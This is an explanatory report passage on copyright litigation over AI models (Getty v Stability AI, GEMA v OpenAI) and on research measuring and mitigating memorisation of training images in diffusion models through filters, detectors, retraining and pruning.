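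2. Stability imported them by letting people in Britain download them.
3. Making them involved copying Getty's photographs, which would have infringed copyright in Britain.
4. The weights are therefore an infringing copy, whether or not they contain any photographs.

SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* explains that the judge accepted that an article can be intangible. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* adds that she regarded the downloads as importation. She also found that Stability would have had the knowledge the law requires, partly because its staff had discussed how often Getty's watermark appeared.

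Getty lost on the last step because the judge held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, and that the weights were not one. The finished model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (ruling quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). On Getty's reading, a table of word frequencies compiled from illegally photocopied novels could be an infringing copy of the novels, even if it contained no sentence from them. The judge's reading avoids that result, but it also means that a company can train a model abroad and bring it into Britain without breaking this rule, as long as the model stores no copies.

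Getty accepted before the ruling that Stable Diffusion did not store its photographs, so the judge did not have to decide what would happen if somebody proved that a particular photograph could be recovered from the weights. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* had shown in 2023 that a small number of pictures could be recovered this way. A claimant who owned one of them could bring a different case from Getty's, although it would cover very few works.

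In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal. She said that no court had previously considered what "infringing copy" means for an AI model and that reasonable lawyers could disagree. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took the question to the Court of Appeal in 2026. The appeal concerns the model's weights, so it cannot settle whether Stable Diffusion's outputs infringed copyright or whether training in Britain would have been lawful.

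The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that Stability brings the weights into Britain only when people download them. Stability's web service runs on servers abroad, so it would presumably remain lawful even if Getty won. A developer could then avoid liability by keeping its model on foreign servers. That would favour companies that can filter their users' requests over those that publish their weights. The advantage would come from the servers' location rather than the filters, because a British server running the same model behind an excellent filter could still hold an infringing copy.

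### The Munich ruling on song lyrics

A week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court reached a different conclusion about a language model. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced much of the lyrics in response to simple requests.

OpenAI argued that its models learn patterns and do not store particular texts, and that users are responsible for what they get the chatbot to write. The court rejected both arguments. It reasoned that the lyrics were too long and specific to have appeared by coincidence, so the model must have memorised them. Copyright law covers copies in any form, including those that a person needs a computer to perceive. The weights therefore contained a copy of the lyrics, even though it existed only as numbers that made certain words likely to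 follow others. The court also held that a German exception for analysing large amounts of text did not cover this lasting copy.

The court held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the lyrics in the chatbot's replies because ordinary requests had been enough to produce them. The ruling was open to appeal and does not bind courts outside Germany.

| | London | Munich |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Photographs | Lyrics of nine songs |
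| Legal question | Whether imported weights were an "infringing copy" | Whether memorised text in the weights was a copy |
| Storage of the works | Getty accepted that the model stored none | The court found that the model had memorised the lyrics |
| Outcome on the weights | Not an infringing copy | Contained copies |

The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because both courts asked whether the model contained the protected work but had different evidence. The Munich court had proof of memorisation and the London court did not, and courts in the two countries might agree if they had the same evidence. The real disagreement would be over how to describe a photograph or a line of lyrics that cannot be found by opening the file of weights but that the right prompt can produce.

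An output filter can block copies of a memorised photograph, but it does not change the model's weights. Suppose a company adds a filter that catches every copy. Users no longer receive the picture, so the only remaining dispute over outputs may be about damages for earlier copies. But if the weights contain a copy in the legal sense, the company still has that copy, and makes another whenever it installs the model on a new server or lets somebody download it. To end the dispute over the weights, the company would have to remove the photograph from the model, get a licence or show that an exception applies.

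In practice, a filter can still affect a dispute over the weights, because copyright owners usually discover memorisation through outputs. GEMA could point to the lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced. If OpenAI had blocked them from the start, the model might have memorised them just as thoroughly, but GEMA would have found that much harder to prove. It might have needed access to the unfiltered model, which a company is unlikely to offer voluntarily. Effective filters therefore reduce the harm to copyright owners but also hide the best evidence of a separate infringement in the weights.

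### American and European guidance on safeguards

The US Copyright Office discussed both issues in the third part of its report on copyright and AI, released in pre-publication form in May 2025. In the Office's view, which is close to the position the Munich court later adopted, whether copying or distributing a model's weights can infringe depends on whether the model has memorised a substantial amount of the work's protected expression.

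The office said that effective limits on a model's outputs, such as filters, can count in a developer's favour when a court decides whether training was fair use. One factor is how much of a work the developer used. Training normally uses whole works, which counts against the developer, but the office thought this should matter less if the public cannot get the protected material out of the model. Courts do not have to follow the report. If they do, a filter could help to defend the training as well as prevent further copies, and Midjourney's decision not to protect the studios' characters could weaken its fair use defence.

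Companies that sign the copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, promise to use "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to stop their models from reproducing protected training material in ways that infringe copyright. This promise applies whether a company runs the model in its own product or supplies it to others. Signatories also promise to forbid infringing uses in their terms, or in the model's documentation if it is open source, and to accept complaints from copyright owners.

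The code is voluntary. Signing it is a recognised way for companies to show that they meet the EU AI Act's requirement to have a copyright policy, but they can also meet it in other ways. Like the studios' proposed order against Midjourney, the code sets no acceptable error rate, so it is unclear how reliable a safeguard must be to count as "appropriate". The code covers training material that a model reproduces, which clearly includes a memorised photograph but less clearly includes a famous character in a new pose.

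European courts may give companies a stronger reason to filter. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The case concerns news articles, and the adviser's opinion does not bind the judges. If they agree, companies operating generators in the EU will find it harder to leave responsibility for infringing outputs with their users.

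## Copies that appeared under 100,000 ordinary prompts

The Munich court held OpenAI responsible for copied lyrics because ordinary requests were enough to produce them. For images, early demonstrations of copying mostly used captions from the training data, which few users would type. In 2023, Somepalli and colleagues tested prompts that users had written. Their study is the main evidence that image generators sometimes copy when nobody asks them to, and that a filter could not reasonably list all the prompts that cause this.

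### The test and its margin of error

The researchers randomly sampled 100,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts by Stable Diffusion users, and generated pictures from them with Stable Diffusion 2.1. They used the copy detector SSCD to compare each picture with about 400 million images, roughly 40% of the training data. About 1,200 pictures, or 1.2%, had a similarity score above 0.5 with a training image, which means they probably reproduce at least an object from it.

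Somepalli and colleagues found a copying rate of 1.88% in 2022, using training captions as prompts. The rates aren't directly comparable, because the earlier study tested a different version of the model and searched only 12 million images. Still, copying did not require prompts taken from the training data.

The 1.2% figure leaves out any copy whose original was only in the 60% of the data that the researchers did not search. If every original appeared once, and the searched part was a random sample, a full search would have found about 3%. The true figure is probably lower, because models tend to copy images that appear many times, and an image that appeared five times at random places in the data had a 92% chance of being in the searched part at least once.

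Some of the matches were false. SSCD gave high scores to pictures with simple textures or a similar style, and it made mistakes with cartoons, possibly because it was trained mostly on real photographs. The paper does not report how many of the 1,200 matches were false. Even if only 0.5% of the pictures that copied nothing scored above 0.5, they would account for about 500 of the matches.

Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, argue that a similarity score means little unless researchers know how high pictures score when the model has memorised nothing. They compare each suspected image with N control images that the model has not memorised:

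p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If 4 of 999 controls score as high as the suspected image, p is 0.005, so such a score would be unusual without memorisation. The test confirmed 36 of 61 images from MemBench, a benchmark of images that Stable Diffusion has memorised. The threshold allowed for about 5% of the confirmed images to be wrong. A version of the test that looks for occasional copying confirmed 46.

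The controls have to be chosen carefully. When the researchers ranked each image against random images instead, the test wrongly confirmed 596 of 2,365 images that the model had not memorised. A picture made from a photograph's caption will resemble that photograph more than it resembles a random one. The 2023 study had no controls of this kind, so its 1.2% is the share of pictures that a detector flagged. The share that were copies may be higher or lower.

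### Copies that the prompt did not mention

In some cases the prompt named what the model copied, such as the actor Jake Gyllenhaal. A blocklist could catch that prompt, but it would also block new pictures of him. In another case, a user asked for a flower made of fire on a black background, in the style of a particular artist. The result matched a training image whose caption described orchids by a different artist. A filter that protected the orchid picture by its title, subject or artist would not have caught this prompt. The paper gives examples of such cases but does not count them.

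A longer list would not solve this problem, because whether a prompt produces a copy also depends on the random noise from which generation starts. Suppose a prompt produces a copy in 2 of every 100 pictures. An input filter receives the same text each time, so it has to allow all 100 requests or refuse them all. Refusing them prevents 2 copies but blocks 98 new pictures. In general, if a prompt produces a copy with probability q, a fraction 1 − q of its refusals will be mistaken, even if the filter's estimate of q is exact. Input filters therefore work best on prompts that nearly always produce a copy, as the title of a very famous photograph might.

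Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, traced one group of unrequested copies to online shops. Print-on-demand companies put many different designs on the same stock photograph, such as one of a person in a plain T-shirt. The photograph then appears repeatedly in the training data with only the design changed, and the model may learn to reproduce the rest. Software that looks for whole-image duplicates may miss the repetition because the designs differ.

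The researchers generated 11,400 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using prompts that combined 108 short product names with simple colours or patterns. Prompts for 43 of the product names produced copies, which reproduced 67 different stock images. Some copies showed the faces of real fashion models, although the prompts asked only for clothing. An input filter could prevent these copies only by refusing ordinary requests for T-shirts.

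They also reran 35 short prompts in which real users had included these product names, and 15 produced copies. The researchers chose prompts that were likely to cause copying, so that proportion is a poor guide to ordinary use. In DiffusionDB, the product names appeared in 818 of 1.8 million prompts, or about 45 per 100,000. Even if all 45 produced copies, they would account for less than 4% of the matches in the 2023 test, so most of those matches probably came from other kinds of prompts.

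### Repeated images and captions that act as keys

Somepalli and colleagues tested researchers' main explanation for copying, which was that some training images are repeated. They searched 8 million images for groups of at least 250 near-duplicates, found about 50 groups, and prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 40 captions from each. The model copied the images in some groups, but only where the captions were also similar.

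Stable Diffusion 2.1 copied almost none of these images. Deduplicating its training data probably helped, but Kim and No point out that version 2.1 also has a different text encoder, which no longer fills the unused part of a short prompt with copies of the end marker. Comparing the two versions therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from deduplication. Version 2.1 still copied some images in the test with ordinary prompts, so deduplication did not eliminate copying.

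The mathematics of training helps to explain why captions matter. Because training minimises squared error, the model's best guess is the average of the possible answers. At the start of generation, when the picture is almost pure noise, the caption is nearly the only clue:

best guess at the clean image ≈ average of the training images with that caption

If a thousand different photographs share the caption "a dog", their average is a blur, and the model has to work out a particular dog in later steps. When a caption belongs to only one photograph, the average is that photograph, so the first step can already lead towards a copy. A real model doesn't learn every caption this precisely, but it comes closer when training repeats the same image and caption many times. Somepalli and colleagues compare highly specific captions to keys that retrieve single images from the model's memory.

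They tested the idea by training Stable Diffusion 2.1 further on small sets of images, changing one factor at a time. They generated 4,000 pictures from each model, using the training captions as prompts, and recorded the 95th percentile of the similarity scores. A 95th percentile of 0.6 means the most similar 5% of the pictures scored at least 0.6.

In one set of runs, the images stayed the same and only the captions changed. Copying was lowest when every image had the caption "An image" and highest when each had its own description. Unique strings of random words led to less copying than the descriptions did. Captions apparently lead to more copying when they are specific to one image and also describe what it shows.

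In another set of runs, the researchers varied how often images were repeated. Copying increased with repetition when each image kept the same caption, but decreased with repetition when each image had 20 different captions. This is compatible with the runs in which distinctive captions increased copying, because a unique caption always leads to the same image, whereas 20 captions divide the repetitions between them. In the runs on 10,000 images, the model saw each image about 160 times on average. If those repetitions were split between 20 captions, it would see each pairing of image and caption only about 8 times.

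The amount of data and the length of training affect copying even without captions. Majhi and Bagchi trained small diffusion models on tiny photographs and generated 500 pictures from each. A model trained on 100 photographs produced 483 copies, one trained on 500 produced 103, and one trained on 1,000 produced 2. When they trained the 1,000-photograph model for three times as long, it produced 24.

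Somepalli and colleagues also found that simple images were more likely to score as copies. Their measures of image complexity correlated with similarity at about −0.3. Part of this effect may come from the detector, SSCD, which also gives false matches for simple textures.

### Remedies that vary the captions

The researchers then tried to disrupt the link between a caption and a single image, either during training or by changing the prompt when a user requests a picture. The table shows the scores for models trained on 10,000 captioned images. Lower scores are better.

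| Remedy | Nothing repeated | Images repeated | Images and captions repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.638 | 0.576 | 0.663 |
| Training: several captions per image | 0.420 | 0.470 | 0.470 |
| Training: noise added to text embeddings | 0.560 | 0.508 | 0.598 |
| Training: some captions replaced with random words | 0.565 | 0.586 | 0.580 |
| Generation: noise added to text embeddings | 0.615 | 0.553 | 0.639 |
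| Generation: random words added or substituted | 0.524 | 0.489 | 0.555 |
| Generation: random numbers added | 0.556 | 0.497 | 0.568 |

Training on several captions per image worked best in all three cases. When both images and captions were repeated, it lowered the score from 0.663 to 0.470, so fewer than 5% of the pictures were above the usual threshold of 0.5. Randomly changing words at generation lowered the score to 0.555, so at least 5% were above it.

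Using several captions hardly affected picture quality and slightly improved one measure of it, but a developer has to generate the captions and train the model on them. Random word changes work with an existing model, though they also change what the user asked for, and the pictures matched the original prompts slightly less well.

These scores are more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting how often a commercial generator will copy, because the researchers trained the models on many repetitions of the same small set of images and prompted them with the training captions.

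In Majhi and Bagchi's stricter test, random prompt changes removed the evidence of memorisation for two thirds of the confirmed images, but the model still copied the other third. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) builds on the approach that worked best in 2023. Its method trains the model on a different variation of the caption each time and checks the finished pictures for copies.

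### Using a copy detector as an output filter

The flower prompt is good evidence against relying on input filters. It does not support the broader claim by Somepalli and colleagues that filters are only "band-aid solutions", because an output filter can examine the picture. The researchers found the 1,200 matches the way such a filter would. An output filter on Stable Diffusion 2.1 that used SSCD with the same stored images and threshold would have flagged all of them, whatever the prompts. It would also have blocked the false matches and missed any copies that the researchers missed.

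The paper recommends a similar approach. A developer could discard a picture that closely matches a training image, or a known group of duplicates, and generate another. The developer already has the training data, so it would not need copyright owners to supply their originals.

Generating another picture works well when copying is rare. Suppose a prompt produces a copy with probability q, and the detector catches a share d of copies. If the system keeps trying until a picture passes, and each attempt is independent, the user receives a copy with probability

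q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

If a prompt produces a copy 1.2% of the time and the detector catches 80% of copies, regenerating flagged images lowers the chance of showing the user a copy to about 0.24%. If the prompt produces a copy 95% of the time, the chance falls only to 79%, because each retry is another opportunity for the detector to miss a copy. Refusing after the first detected copy would lower it to 19%. A good system would therefore retry once or twice at most, then refuse or change the prompt.

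How well this works depends on the detector. Di, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, labelled 1,500 pictures generated from prompts known to cause copying. The detector SSCD distinguished near-exact copies from new pictures almost perfectly. With commonly used thresholds, it was only 66% accurate at distinguishing partial copies from new pictures. Those thresholds caused most of the errors, since a better one would have caught 99% of the partial copies and wrongly flagged 1% of the new pictures.

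That test compared each picture with only 498 originals, so false matches would be a bigger problem for a filter that searched hundreds of millions. Di and colleagues also found that SSCD can miss a nearly identical picture if small areas differ. Yarkoni and colleagues describe pictures that combine parts of several photographs, such as one person's tattoo and another's hair. Standard similarity measures can miss these pictures.

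A match with the training data may also be harmless. Somepalli and colleagues say a model may acceptably copy famous paintings and pictures of the Eiffel Tower. The developer would have to exempt such images, or the filter would refuse many legitimate requests.

At least one large company, Google, appears to check generated images for copied material. Its reference page for programmers, *FinishReason*, includes a code for image generation that stopped "due to recitation". Google also says that its filters can block either the prompt or the generated response. The page does not explain what the check compares or how often it makes mistakes.

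*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) argues that developers should offer statistical guarantees about a model's output instead of trying to make its weights resemble those of a model that never saw the data. The paper notes that generators have reproduced copyrighted content they were never explicitly trained on, so removing the originals may not be enough.

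A developer could apply the idea to a copy detector by collecting 99 known copies and setting the threshold at the fifth-lowest score among them. The detector would then miss a new copy of the same kind at most 5% of the time. The guarantee would not cover unfamiliar kinds of copying, such as blends of several photographs, and it would not limit how many pictures that aren't copies the filter blocks.

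### Copying by newer models

Newer models seem to copy less, though none of the later studies described here repeats the 100,000-prompt test on them. *Finding DoRI* (2025) and *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) both link the improvement to deduplicated training data. According to *Finding DoRI*, Stable Diffusion 1.4 is the only model with a comprehensive public list of prompts that trigger memorised images, so comparable tests of other models aren't yet possible.

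Di and colleagues tried the 500 prompts on that list with Stable Diffusion 3 and found little copying. They acknowledge that the newer model may have memorised different images that other prompts would reproduce. Yarkoni and colleagues reused product names that had caused copying in version 1.4 and still obtained some recognisable copies from Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX Schnell and Midjourney v6.1. The copies were less common and often altered. In one case, Stable Diffusion 3.5 kept a person in the same pose but no longer reproduced the whole stock photograph. The paper gives no rate for these models.

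*Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) reports no credible copies in an audit of two generators. The audit flagged a generated picture if it was closer to a training example than 99% of independent human artworks in the same style were to one another. This threshold sensibly allows for ordinary resemblance, but the audit used CLIP and two general measures of visual similarity rather than a copy detector such as SSCD, so it may have missed partial copies.

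Image generators that build a picture piece by piece can memorise images too. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) recovered up to 698 training images from such models. The researchers supplied part of each original and had the model complete it, so the result shows that the models retained these images, but not whether ordinary prompts would reproduce them.

The broadest recent test, by Hoag and colleagues, measured recognisable subjects instead of copied images. The 14 models produced such subjects for an average of 27% to 28% of prompts that described characters, celebrities and logos without naming them. These descriptions were deliberately close to the subjects, so the rate for ordinary prompts is probably much lower. The automatic detector was also only 68% accurate on a separate set of labelled images, and it tended to detect protected subjects that were not there.

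## Detecting and removing memorised images inside the model

A prompt blocklist depends on someone choosing the right words, and a copy detector needs the original picture. A company that runs its own generator can also look for signs of memorisation in the model's calculations as the model produces an image. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector that does this without a list of works or the training data. Other researchers have tried to remove memorised images from the model, which is harder to do and to check.

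### Comparing the prompt with an empty prompt

At each step of generation, a diffusion model normally makes two noise predictions, one with the user's prompt and one with an empty prompt. The software combines them by the negative-prompt formula, with the empty prompt as the negative one. Wen and colleagues measure the size of the difference between the two predictions and average it over the steps:

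d = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖ε(xₜ, p) − ε(xₜ, ∅)‖

Here xₜ is the partly denoised image at step t, p is the prompt, ∅ is the empty prompt and T is the number of steps measured. The double bars stand for the length of the list of differences, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose an image had only two values, and the model predicted noise of (0.5, 0.6) with the prompt and (0.2, 0.2) without it. The differences are 0.3 and 0.4, so the length is 0.5. If the prompt changed the prediction to (3.2, 4.2), the length would be 5. The detector flags a prompt when d is above a threshold. (The paper has "beneath" at this point, but its own results show that memorised prompts have the larger values.)

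With an ordinary prompt, the starting noise determines much of the layout and colouring, and the text only adjusts them. Different prompts often give similar layouts if they start from the same noise. With a memorised prompt, the starting noise hardly matters, and every attempt produces the same picture. The text therefore has to move the image far from what the noise would otherwise have produced, so the model's predictions with and without the text differ greatly.

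Wen and colleagues tested the detector on 500 prompts that made Stable Diffusion 1 reproduce training images, and on 2,000 prompts that they assumed were not memorised. The 2,000 came from web captions, a standard caption set, users' prompts and random strings. The table shows the share of memorised prompts that the detector caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of the others. The last row shows the result for a version of Nasr and colleagues' 2023 approach, which compares many pictures from the same prompt.

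| Method | Pictures per prompt | Steps measured | Memorised prompts caught | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise difference | 1 | First only | 76.0% | 0.2 seconds |
| Noise difference | 1 | First 10 of 50 | 94.4% | 1.9 seconds |
| Noise difference | 4 | First only | 91.2% | 0.8 seconds |
| Noise difference | 4 | First 10 of 50 | 98.2% | 7.5 seconds |
| Comparing finished pictures | 16 | All 50 | 52.3% | 39.6 seconds |

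The detector adds almost no computation, since the generator makes both predictions anyway, and the company can stop generating the image after the first step if the value is too high. It also checks for all memorised images at once, so its flags are correct more often than those of a filter for one photographer's work. If 1.2% of a million prompts produced copies, as in the 2023 test on ordinary prompts, the fastest version would catch 9,120 of the 12,000 copies and wrongly flag 9,880 other prompts, so nearly half of its flags would be correct.

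Real prompts would probably give worse results, because the test used prompts that produce strong copies. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* that existing detectors do much worse when a model has memorised only part of an image. They noticed that memorised regions give unusual weight to the final text token in the last step of generation. Software can use this to find the copied region and measure the noise difference only there, but it has to finish generating the image first.

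The detector also does not show whether a memorised image has an owner, or who that owner is. One of Wen and colleagues' examples is Hokusai's *Great Wave*, which is out of copyright. Changing a flagged prompt is therefore often better than refusing it.

### Finding the responsible words and changing the prompt

The same measurement shows which words cause the copying. For each token, the software calculates how strongly the noise difference responds to a slight change in that token's embedding. A token with a large effect probably leads the model to the memorised picture.

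In Wen and colleagues' examples, changing the two highest-scoring tokens stopped the model from reproducing the memorised image, while changing several of the others did not. In one case, removing the artist's name made no difference. Some of the responsible tokens were symbols or trivial-looking words that a moderator would not think to ban. A service could show users these tokens and suggest that they rephrase, although the paper gives no figure for how often this works.

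The software can also make the change itself. It adjusts the prompt's embedding in small steps to reduce the noise difference at the start of generation, and stops when the difference reaches a target. This took up to 6 seconds on the researchers' equipment and used extra memory. A lower target prevents more copying but moves the embedding further from what the user typed, so the picture fits the request less well.

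The size of that drawback depends on how strongly the model has memorised the image. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) tested the adjustment on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For prompts that had produced exact copies, the typical SSCD similarity to the original fell from 0.83 to 0.04, while the CLIP score, which measures how well the image matches the prompt, fell only from 0.32 to 0.30.

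In *CopyJudge*, Liu and colleagues used a harder case, a model that Wen and colleagues had deliberately trained on 200 images repeated 200 times each. The average infringement score fell only from 0.87 to 0.61, and the match with the prompt fell by about 8%. Rewriting the prompt in words lowered the score further, to 0.47, with a slightly larger loss of fidelity, though CopyJudge again produced both the suggestions and the scores.

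### Keeping closer to the request

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Privacy-Utility Trade-offs to Mitigate Memorization in Diffusion Models*, looked at why the adjustment reduces fidelity so much. It avoids the copy only by moving the embedding, so stronger protection always moves the prompt further from its meaning. They also found that the noise difference can start low and rise again later, and the copy may then reappear. They made two changes, which apply only when the detector flags a prompt.

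The first is to replace the adjusted embedding with a paraphrase. GPT-4 writes up to 25 alternatives, and the software takes the first one whose noise difference is below the threshold, or the one with the lowest difference if none is. For one memorised podcast cover, adjusting the embedding reduced the noise difference to 1.15, while a paraphrase reduced it to 0.78 and stayed closer to the original meaning. Each alternative takes about 0.9 seconds and costs about $0.02, so trying all 25 would take more than 20 seconds and cost about $0.50. That is slow and expensive for one picture, though only flagged prompts would need the search.

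The second change is to use the user's original prompt as a negative prompt. Each step then steers the picture away from the memorised image, including later steps where the copy might otherwise return. In one case, the best paraphrase reduced the value only from 7.48 to 6.02, but the steering still prevented the copy.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the combination reduced copying more than adjusting the embedding did at the same fidelity. The improvement was larger for copies of whole images than for partial ones. If the detector misses a prompt, the model generates the image as usual and the user gets the copy.

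A test from October 2026 gives an idea of how much those misses matter. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, by Joo, Kim and colleagues, presents a method that spreads the generator's attention over neighbouring words early on, then strengthens the prompt's own words and weakens the filler tokens after them. Applied to all 500 memorised prompts in the test, it cut the average similarity to the originals from 0.55 to 0.21. When it was applied only to prompts flagged by Wen and colleagues' detector, at a 5% false-positive rate, the average fell to 0.35.

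Selective treatment therefore achieved about 59% of the possible reduction, which suggests that the detector missed many more prompts than the 2024 results would lead one to expect. The newer set may have been harder, since its average similarity was 0.55 before treatment, while Wen and colleagues describe theirs as prompts with scores above 0.7. Selective treatment has the advantage of leaving most ordinary requests untouched, and the average quality score for ordinary prompts barely changed.

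Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, intervened in a smaller part of the model: the attention heads, which compare the prompt with the developing picture in parallel. For memorised prompts, a few heads in the early layers reacted far more strongly to the text than the rest. Weakening the three strongest heads in each of the first four layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 cut similarity from 0.51 to 0.16 and reduced the match with the prompt from 0.30 to 0.26. Doing the same in all 16 layers cut similarity to 0.07, but the match fell to 0.17 and the pictures had much less to do with the prompt.

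These methods are fast enough for a commercial service. Lian and colleagues' method took 1,115 seconds for 500 samples, compared with 1,490 for adjusting the embedding. Kim and No report a method that takes no longer than ordinary generation. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave these methods out, just as they can leave out an output filter.

### Changing the training

A developer who has not yet trained the model has more options. The most established is deduplicating the training data, which needs no list of protected works because software can find duplicate images. Deduplication reduces memorisation but does not eliminate it.

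Researchers at first thought that deduplicating training data had nearly eliminated memorisation. Hintersdorf and colleagues looked for memorised prompts in Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd IF, both trained on deduplicated data, and found none that they considered properly memorised. Joo and colleagues later worked with 219 memorised prompts for Stable Diffusion 2.0. They also ran 48 prompts associated with partial copying on DeepFloyd IF, and 56 of the 144 resulting pictures reproduced part of a training image. They chose those prompts because copying was likely, so 39% is not a general rate, but the result shows that failing to find copies is weak evidence that a model has none.

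Wen and colleagues' signal can also detect memorisation during training. If an image and its caption produce an unusually large noise difference, the model has probably begun to memorise them, and the software skips that pair. In their test, the extra prediction lengthened training by about 10%, from roughly 9 hours to 10.

The March 2026 paper *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* builds on the 2023 finding that varied captions reduce copying. An object detector finds the main objects in each training picture and records their rough positions. The software adds these details to the caption to make several versions, one of which might mention a dog at the bottom left, and picks one each time the picture comes up in training. It favours versions that CLIP scores as a good match for the picture.

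The model trained this way had a copy rate of 2.6%, compared with 3.2%, 5.3% and 7.4% for three other models. Its pictures also matched their prompts less well, with a CLIP score of 23.1 against 27.8 to 33.2 for the others. The paper describes the method as preserving this match, which is hard to reconcile with the lowest score in the comparison. Differences between the models may also explain some of the gap in copying.

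The copy rates come from the paper's own detector, which combines features for local detail, general content and texture. The researchers had only about 25 exact copies to test it on. The paper describes the detector as robust to altered images, and in one example the similarity score stayed fairly high when they changed the generated picture. But flipping the picture horizontally lowered the score from 0.974 to 0.886, below the 0.938 threshold for a copy, so the detector would have missed a mirror image of a picture it had correctly identified.

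### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure alters a trained model so that it no longer produces a named subject or style. A typical method trains the model further until a prompt containing the name produces what a more general prompt would. For example, a prompt naming a particular cartoon mouse would give the same result as "a cartoon mouse". The change is in the weights, so an operator can't switch it off as easily as a filter.

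Concept erasure is a poor way to remove a memorised photograph. *Finding DoRI* (2025) gives the example of a memorised picture of a car. The developer wants the model to stop reproducing that picture but still draw cars, whereas concept erasure would remove cars altogether and might not remove the picture. When the researchers tried two erasure methods on memorised images and then searched for other ways to make the model produce them, they recovered 97% and 98% of the images.

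*Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods For Diffusion Models?* reports tests that recovered concepts these methods were meant to remove, so such concepts may remain in some form after erasure.

### Switching off the units that seem to store an image

Hintersdorf and colleagues thought they had found a more precise solution. A neuron is a unit in the network that combines many inputs into one number, its activation. They looked for neurons that reacted abnormally to a memorised prompt, using

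z = (a − μ) / σ

where a is the neuron's activation for that prompt, μ is its average for ordinary prompts and σ is its standard deviation. If a neuron normally averages 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and reaches 5 for the memorised prompt, z is 6.

The software switches off the neurons with the highest z and checks whether the prompt still leads to the same picture from different starting noise. If it does, the software lowers the cut-off and tries again. Once the copying stops, it turns the neurons back on one at a time and leaves off only those that affect the copying.

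The selection typically left four neurons for each prompt that produced an exact copy, and in 28 cases a single neuron was enough. Two neurons, one connected with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers, together accounted for 17% of these prompts. Switching off the selected neurons lowered similarity to the originals from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off random ones lowered it only to 0.80. General image quality hardly changed even with 750 neurons off.

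This looked like a good remedy for open-weight models. A developer could delete the neurons before release, with no filter to maintain and no extra computation during generation. The method needed little more than a list of memorised prompts.

### Whether the image has gone

*Finding DoRI*, by a team that included Hintersdorf, tested whether pruning (deleting these units or connections) had removed the images or only stopped the usual prompts from producing them. The researchers pruned models with the 2024 method, NeMo, and with Wanda, which deletes about 1% of the connections in certain layers. They then used software to search for other inputs, embeddings rather than words, that would still produce each image. An image counted as recovered if at least one of ten generated pictures was a close copy.

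| Model | Pruning method | Copied with the usual prompt | Copied after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Wanda | 0% | 53% |

A long enough search might make a model produce almost any picture, memorised or not, because an embedding of a whole prompt contains tens of thousands of numbers. To check whether the search itself had created the images, the researchers ran the same search on images that the model had not memorised, and it recovered almost none. Reliably producing an arbitrary image took at least ten times as long. The pruned models therefore still held something specific to the memorised images.

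The paper also presents evidence against the idea that a few units store each image. For one memorised picture, the researchers ran 100 searches from random starting points. All succeeded, and the embeddings they found were widely scattered. The activations varied about as much between these inputs as between prompts for different memorised images. The two pruning methods also tended to select weights in different layers. Deleting 10% of the connections with Wanda removed the images but badly damaged the model's other pictures.

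Lian and colleagues trace memorisation to a few attention heads, which seems to contradict this. But they measured copying only from known prompts and did not search for other inputs. Both findings could be correct if the heads carry the prompt's signal to the memorised image, which the model stores more widely. Hintersdorf and colleagues suggested something similar in 2024, that the neurons they had identified trigger the copying and other parts of the network carry it out. If so, pruning would block the prompt's route to the image without removing the image from the model.

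This matters less when people can use the model only through a hosted service. Customers type words and cannot supply an arbitrary embedding, so pruning may prevent nearly all the copying they would see. Someone with the weights can supply any embedding. The result is also relevant to whether the weights legally count as a copy, because a pruned model may still contain the picture.

*Finding DoRI* proposes retraining the whole model instead. The researchers generated new pictures with content similar to each memorised image, then trained the model to produce them from the inputs that had brought out the original. During training, they kept searching for more such inputs and mixed in ordinary captioned images to preserve the model's general ability.

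After five passes of retraining through the data, the search recovered 2% of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 6% from version 2.0, with no loss of image quality on the usual measure. An earlier method for removing individual images left 39% recoverable in version 1.4. Training only a small set of added weights, with the original weights unchanged, did not work. The five-pass retraining gave the best removal results among the methods tested, but the researchers checked it with the same kind of search they had used in training, so a different search might recover more.

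### What each remedy needs and leaves behind

| Remedy | What the developer needs | What stays in the model | Use against characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting memorised prompts and changing them | Control of the generation software | Every memorised image | Probably little |
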